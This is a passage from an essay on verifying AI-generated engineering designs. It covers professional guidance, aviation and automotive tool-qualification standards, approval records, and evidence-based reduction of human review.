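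The American Institute of Architects, a membership body that doesn't license anyone, says in its *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2026) that qualified professionals must review all AI output and that firms should tell clients when and how they use AI. Legal 500 points out that none of these organizations has established a nationally binding verification method for architects.

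British Columbia has more specific binding rules. The bylaws of its regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, require engineers to document a risk assessment and their checks, and a separate professional to review high-risk work. The regulator's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) is an advisory on applying those bylaws to AI, and Ontario's regulator has adopted it as a guideline. The advisory recommends against relying on AI output in safety-related projects unless the engineer understands the process and reasoning behind it. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly all language models, since nobody can fully trace how one reaches an answer. A more workable standard would require the engineer to understand why the design itself works.

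A professional body can also set rules that its members must follow. Since 9 March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has imposed mandatory requirements on members and regulated firms worldwide. Its *Key elements of the professional standard* requires firms to assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool.

### When a tool's output may go unchecked

None of these rules specifies when an engineer may trust a tool without checking its output. Aviation and the car industry decide this more precisely through *tool qualification*, which means collecting evidence that a tool is reliable enough for one stated use. Their standards cover software and electronics, but the same reasoning can apply to other designs.

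DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for tools. A tool needs qualification if a company uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. Qualification has five levels, with level 1 the strictest, and a tool that could insert an error needs more evidence than one that could only overlook an error.

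Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, engineers first assess whether an error by a tool could put a fault into a safety-related part or leave one undetected. If it could, they assess how confident they can be that another step would prevent or detect the error. A tool needs no qualification if its errors could do neither, or if another step would very probably catch them. Otherwise, the required evidence depends on how likely detection is and how dangerous a failure would be.

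The table applies both standards to AI. The aviation levels are for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

| Use of AI | Aviation | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| A generator writes code, and engineers verify it as fully as any other code | No qualification | None if those checks would very probably catch its errors |
| A generator writes code, and the company skips some required checks | Level 1 | Needed unless the remaining checks would very probably catch its errors |
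| An AI reviewer adds an opinion, and every required check still takes place | No qualification | None if those checks would very probably catch what it misses |
| An AI reviewer replaces a required review | Level 5 | Needed unless a later check would very probably catch what it misses |
| A pass from an AI reviewer justifies dropping a different check | Level 4 | Needed unless a later check would very probably catch what it misses |

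A company has to measure whether its other checks justify that confidence. The cryptographic chip's existing tests missed 7% to 20% of the deliberate design changes that altered its behaviour, so passing those tests would be a weak reason to trust a generator. Correlated errors and automation bias can also make the remaining checks weaker than they look.

Qualifying a language model is difficult because the company must first state exactly what the model has to do. It can test whether the model flags every regulator whose resistors give an output more than 2% from the specified voltage, but "find the flaws in this schematic" is too vague to test completely. At the strictest levels, the company also needs evidence about how the tool was developed, including requirements that its developers can trace to the code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which have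 no individual requirements to trace.

Changes to the model make this harder still. Qualification applies to one version in one set-up, so evidence collected before an update may no longer hold. Engineers and Geoscientists BC note that if an AI system keeps learning, its output may need validation at every use. If a company is allowed to download a model, it can store a copy that doesn't change, but it also has to keep the prompt, the connected programs and any random choices in the answers the same.

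A fixed program that checks the model's output may be easier to qualify than the model itself. For example, a language model could propose two resistor values, and a short program could calculate the resulting voltage. The company could then change the model without requalifying the program, but it would still need other checks for everything the program doesn't calculate.

### A usable approval record

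Legal 500 describes a hypothetical building permit set in which a language model has combined the building code with another jurisdiction's amendment. The resulting rule doesn't exist in the code that applies, but the architect seals the documents because nobody was assigned to trace the citation. A good approval record would show the architect, before signing, that nobody had been assigned this check.

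The record should let another engineer work out what the approver knew. This invented example is for the oil-tank bracket.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Design | Drawing revision D, and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the CAD file |
| Specification | Revision 4, with a 20-kilogram tank and a strap that must hold it if the bracket breaks |
| Generator | The AI model's name and version, the prompt, and the dimensions it could change |
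| Checks | The program, inputs, result, date and responsible person for each check, including a stress calculation based directly on the specification and a test in which a worker sawed through the bracket |
| Findings dismissed | The AI reviewer objected that 11 mm holes were too large for 10 mm bolts. J. Novak dismissed this because the specification calls for that clearance. |
| Open assumptions | The vibration measurements come from one machine, and nobody has tested rust and vibration together |
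| Approval | The engineer's name and the date, for the first 50 machines only. A change to the drawing, steel or specification ends the approval. |

The dismissed findings and open assumptions are useful if a bracket later cracks. The manufacturer can see immediately that nobody tested rust and vibration together, and can check the other 49 machines for rust. The assumptions also help before release, because an approver who won't accept one can ask for another test.

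The company should save the AI model's output as well as the model's version, because the provider may withdraw that version. British Columbia requires engineers to keep project records for at least ten years after a project ends. A manufacturer that expects a bracket to last twenty years should keep the bracket's record for more than twenty years.

A record doesn't prove that a review was good. Without one, though, a firm has to rely on people's memories to show that the review took place, according to Legal 500. Insurers may also ask for evidence of how a firm checks AI-assisted work.

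### The case against individual approval

Suppose an AI system produces 40 circuit board designs a day and one engineer has to approve each of them. In an eight-hour day, the engineer has 12 minutes per design, which is far too little time to compare its connections with the datasheets. If the engineer signs all 40 anyway, the company has somebody to blame, but its customers get little protection.

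A person can also make a good check worse. Suppose a program misses 2% of flawed designs, and an engineer who can overrule it wrongly dismisses one in ten of its real alarms. If the engineer finds none of the flaws the program missed, the combined missed-flaw rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%

Even if the engineer found every flaw the program missed, the rate would still be 9.8%. Once a program has proved this reliable, an engineer should dismiss its alarms only with a new calculation or a second engineer's agreement.

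Delaying a safety improvement can also lead to injuries. Suppose a new guard for the wood chipper would prevent four serious injuries a year across the 40,000 machines in use. If approval delays the guard by three months, one more person will be seriously injured on average. Approval is worth the delay only if it prevents at least as much harm.

Professional bodies also benefit from rules that require their members' work. AIA calls for human review in the same guidance where it says it wants to protect the "professional scope and value of architectural services". Its advice may still be right, but this interest is a reason to ask for evidence that each review prevents harm.

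People other than the approver could also share responsibility. NSPE wants people who develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure. The developers could correct a fault that appears in thousands of designs, which an engineer approving one bracket could not. But they wouldn't know how heavy the tank is, so somebody who knows the machine would still have to approve the bracket's use.

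These objections are good reasons to stop having people recheck everything, but they are weaker arguments against making a named person responsible for the release. An engineer can be responsible for a process that releases many similar designs, as long as the engineer chose its limits, sees evidence of its errors and has the power to stop it.

### Reducing human review as evidence accumulates

The table lists the proposed reduction in review for each class of design and the evidence a firm should have before making it. A firm can't reduce review of sealed work if doing so would breach its state's rules on responsible charge or control.

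| Class of design | Possible reduction | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway parts, such as plastic test brackets | Nobody reviews each part, and a named employee answers for the rules | A reliable way to keep the parts out of finished products, and several months of use without harm |
| Variants of one tested design, such as similar brackets for small tanks | An engineer approves the whole family and its limits, then reviews random samples | Physical tests at the extremes of the family, and several hundred fully reviewed variants with no serious flaw |
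| Compliance with exact written rules, such as lighting limits | A program decides ordinary cases, and people handle appeals and unusual buildings | Low missed-flaw and false-alarm rates on old applications, including ones with wrong measurements |
| Circuit boards that endanger nobody | An engineer reviews only power supplies, connections between groups, and alarms | A blind comparison in which this misses no more serious flaws than a full review, followed by no rise in customer returns |
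| Digital circuits with formal proofs | Engineers review the properties and assumptions instead of every line of code | Properties that catch nearly all mutants and the company's own past mistakes |
| Bridges and other designs that could kill | Programs take over individual steps, but engineers still review and approve each design | Blind tests showing that the program misses fewer serious flaws than engineers do at that step |

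To collect this evidence, a company can continue its full reviews while recording which designs would have passed the reduced one. Suppose engineers fully review 300 brackets that would have passed and find no serious flaws. The 3/n rule for clean tests then puts an upper limit of about 1% on the share of such brackets with a serious flaw, but only if the engineers never miss one. If they miss 30% of flaws, the limit rises to

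3 / (300 × 0.7) ≈ 1.4%

Random reviews should continue after the reduction, but they may be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose engineers review one bracket in ten, still miss 30% of flaws, and an update to the generator raises the share of flawed brackets to 5%. Each review then has a 3.5% chance of exposing a flaw, so the company has only about an even chance of finding even one flaw in 20 reviews. By then, the generator will have produced about 200 brackets, of which about 10 will be flawed. The company should return to full review after every update until it has enough evidence about the new version.

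A bridge design firm can't wait for a record of safe use, but it can give a program tasks such as adding up loads once blind tests show that the program does them better than engineers. The engineers could then use the time saved to work on the specification, the joints and the stages of construction.
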